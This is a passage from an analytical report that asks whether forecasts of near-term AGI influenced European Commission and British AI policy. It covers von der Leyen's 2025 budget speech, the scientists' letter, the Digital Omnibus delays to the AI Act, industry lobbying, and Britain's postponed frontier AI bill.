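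These indirect effects are hard to check because the record consists mainly of orders, public remarks and anonymous accounts of private calls. Presidents don't have to give their real reasons in an executive order. If Bessent or Vance heard a date for AGI in a briefing on Mythos, nobody has published it. People who describe such meetings to journalists also often want to make themselves or their side look good. The public record is enough to show that federal officials did not base any of these decisions on a predicted date, but it can't rule out that some official had one in mind.

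More evidence may appear in 2027. Democrats have promised to investigate the ties between the White House and the technology industry, and Senator Ed Markey has suggested that they would issue many subpoenas. Records from the week of 21 May would help establish what Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg told the president, including whether any of them said that AGI was near.

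## Did timeline claims shape European and British policy?

American officials rarely cited a date for AGI when explaining decisions. The president of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, mentioned one in a speech, and the Commission later named the people it had relied on.

### A forecast in a budget speech

On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen told a conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025)).

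She was arguing for a more flexible EU budget, not talking about regulation. The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, and she wanted the next one to leave more room for surprises. The EU had committed 90% of the current budget from the start, and the flexible part came to less than 4%. AI was her first example of how much can change in seven years, and her second was storms, floods and heatwaves. Her case for flexibility is almost as strong without the AI forecast.

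The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, asked the Commission what the claim was based on and got an answer about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge and the scientific literature, and named four experts: Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Jensen Huang and Yoshua Bengio, a prize-winning AI researcher at the University of Montreal.

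RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports that at least one link in the reply had come from ChatGPT and that the ICCL complained about this to the European Ombudsman. Officials may therefore have looked for sources only after the ICCL asked. If so, the speechwriter might not have found the claim in the four named sources.

Von der Leyen's date was also earlier than most of the companies' own. Altman's forecast to the Senate that month ran to January 2029, and Anthropic's range of late 2026 or 2027 only partly overlapped with her date of 2026. She predicted that AI would approach human reasoning, which is a lower bar than AGI and may explain the difference, but she also left out the companies' hedges.

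The comparison with 2050 may exaggerate how far expectations had moved. In 2023, researchers in the AI Impacts survey still gave machines only an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. If the Commission took its old date from surveys like this and its new one mostly from company leaders, part of the 24-year change came from switching sources.

### The scientists' letter

On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, Britain and North America asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). More than 200 academics had signed within a week. The signatories said she had relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", as quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). Their list of her sources included the three executives but not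 Bengio, who is harder to accuse of marketing. However, one professor is far from a scientific consensus, and the executives all had a financial interest in high expectations.

The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year. A spokesperson said "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested" and that planning should prepare for different scenarios (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That claim is more careful than the one in the speech, though von der Leyen had said AI would "approach" human reasoning. MLex's summary and L'Indipendente's translation both changed this to AI reaching human reasoning.

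The scientists called the claim unscientific and inaccurate. The second criticism now looks less convincing. In 2026 AI proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades, so in mathematics at least it has done more than approach human reasoning. Their criticism of the method is still valid, because a forecast can come true even if nobody had good grounds for it.

Shrishak and Birhane (2025) argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that forecasts of near-term AGI affect policy. Their best evidence is the AI Continent plan, in which the European Commission says that the next frontier models should bring "a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". They add that the EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, although data centres already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. They also mention the Commission's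 own generative AI project, which will cost about €7 million over three years.

The plan shows that AGI had entered a policy document as well as a speech. But governments also want data centres for cloud computing and for the AI that people use today, so the forecast may not have caused the spending. Building more data centres also doesn't necessarily mean overseeing developers less. The law that postponed much of the AI Act is more relevant to whether oversight weakened.

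### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, nine days after the scientists published their letter, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends several others at once. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, approved it on 29 June. The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the postponed duties would have begun.

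| Rule | Original start | Start under the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | None | December 2026 |
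| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The omnibus narrowed some duties as well as delaying them. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The AI Act no longer applies directly to industrial machinery, although the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the separate law on machinery.

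The law helps the companies that forecast AGI less than the delays suggest. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models, and it gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them. If a company builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office now generally supervises the chatbot too, and can carry out inspections and impose fines. National authorities keep control in some areas, including policing, border management and banking. If officials had wanted to loosen oversight of frontier developers because AGI was near, they would probably have started with the rules on models.

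### The official reasons

The omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), opens with 47 recitals, numbered paragraphs in which legislators give their reasons. None mentions AGI or predicts what AI will be able to do. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, and on national governments that had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. They wrote that keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant increase in companies' costs. They cited developments in technology as a reason for only one change, the new ban on sexual images, which strengthens the Act.

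Competitiveness was the other main reason. When the Council adopted the law, Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union" (Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*). EU leaders had called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, six months before von der Leyen's speech. They were responding partly to a report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who thought heavy regulation was holding European companies back. From February 2025 the Commission proposed ten omnibus packages, and a belief that AGI is near can hardly explain those on subjects such as farming, chemicals, cars and food safety.

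According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), the Commission estimated that the changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half, about €223 million, would come from relaxing the duty to train staff. Postponing the high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That is a weak excuse for not assessing a 16-month delay to rules on hiring and policing, since a full assessment could have weighed companies' savings against harm to the people the rules protect.

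### Who asked for the delay?

Some governments wanted a delay months before the Commission proposed one. Poland suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In July, 46 executives from companies including Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral also asked for a two-year pause. SpaceDaily reported that they wanted the pause to cover the duties on general-purpose models, but those duties were not paused.

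The executives complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations" and said that companies had to be able to use AI at the scale global competition required, as quoted in heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. Their concern, unlike the American race argument, was that European factories and airlines would adopt AI too slowly, which could happen even if nobody ever built AGI.

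The Commission kept to its timetable that summer and changed its mind only in the autumn. The missing standards explain the change better than von der Leyen's forecast, since the deadline was getting closer and companies still did not know exactly how to comply. Her forecast can't explain the change, because it had been public since May.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that also campaigned against American state laws, asked the EU for fixed start dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, and the EU adopted both. The Commission had already proposed these as the latest possible dates, with an earlier start if standards were ready, so the group was asking for certainty and a guaranteed full delay. Legislators rejected its request for an extra six months to start marking AI-generated content and allowed less time than the Commission had proposed.

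Campaigners see a wider pattern of industry influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compared the Commission's plans with technology companies' requests, and found that the digital industry's yearly lobbying spending had grown from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes it examined closely matched the companies' positions. Several of those changes were to data protection law, in a companion proposal. A match also doesn't prove that lobbying caused a change. On automated decisions, for instance, the campaigners think insurers had more influence than technology companies.

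Industry may also have helped cause the official reason for the delay, which was that the standards were late. In 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (July 2025), campaigners wrote that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards. If they are right, companies benefited from a problem they had partly caused. But the problem was real by then, and Niestadt cites Daniel Schnurr, a researcher at the think tank CERRE, who considered the longer timetable reasonable.

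Late standards, the simplification campaign, lobbying and American criticism of EU rules are enough to explain the omnibus. AGI forecasts may have added to a general fear of falling behind, but there is little evidence that they did. The Commission openly mentioned AGI in its investment plan, so it had no obvious reason to hide the idea when it proposed the omnibus. The new timetable also doesn't fit well with von der Leyen's forecast. If AI began to approach human reasoning in 2026, as she predicted, the rules on AI in hiring and policing will start at least 11 months later.

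### Britain's promised bill

Britain planned a law aimed at frontier developers, so forecasts of AGI were more relevant to that plan than to the EU's rules on hiring software. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's plans for new laws, promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but the list of bills published with it did not include one on AI.

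That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said legislation would come within the next year. It would have required developers to let the government's AI Safety Institute run tests that they already allowed voluntarily. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill until the summer because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which artists and AI companies were fighting over.

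None of the reasons reported in that first year depends on when AGI will arrive. The choice of a broader bill also suggests that ministers were not planning around the companies' forecasts, because a minister who believed Anthropic's forecast would have had good reason to pass the short bill on testing first and leave copyright for later.
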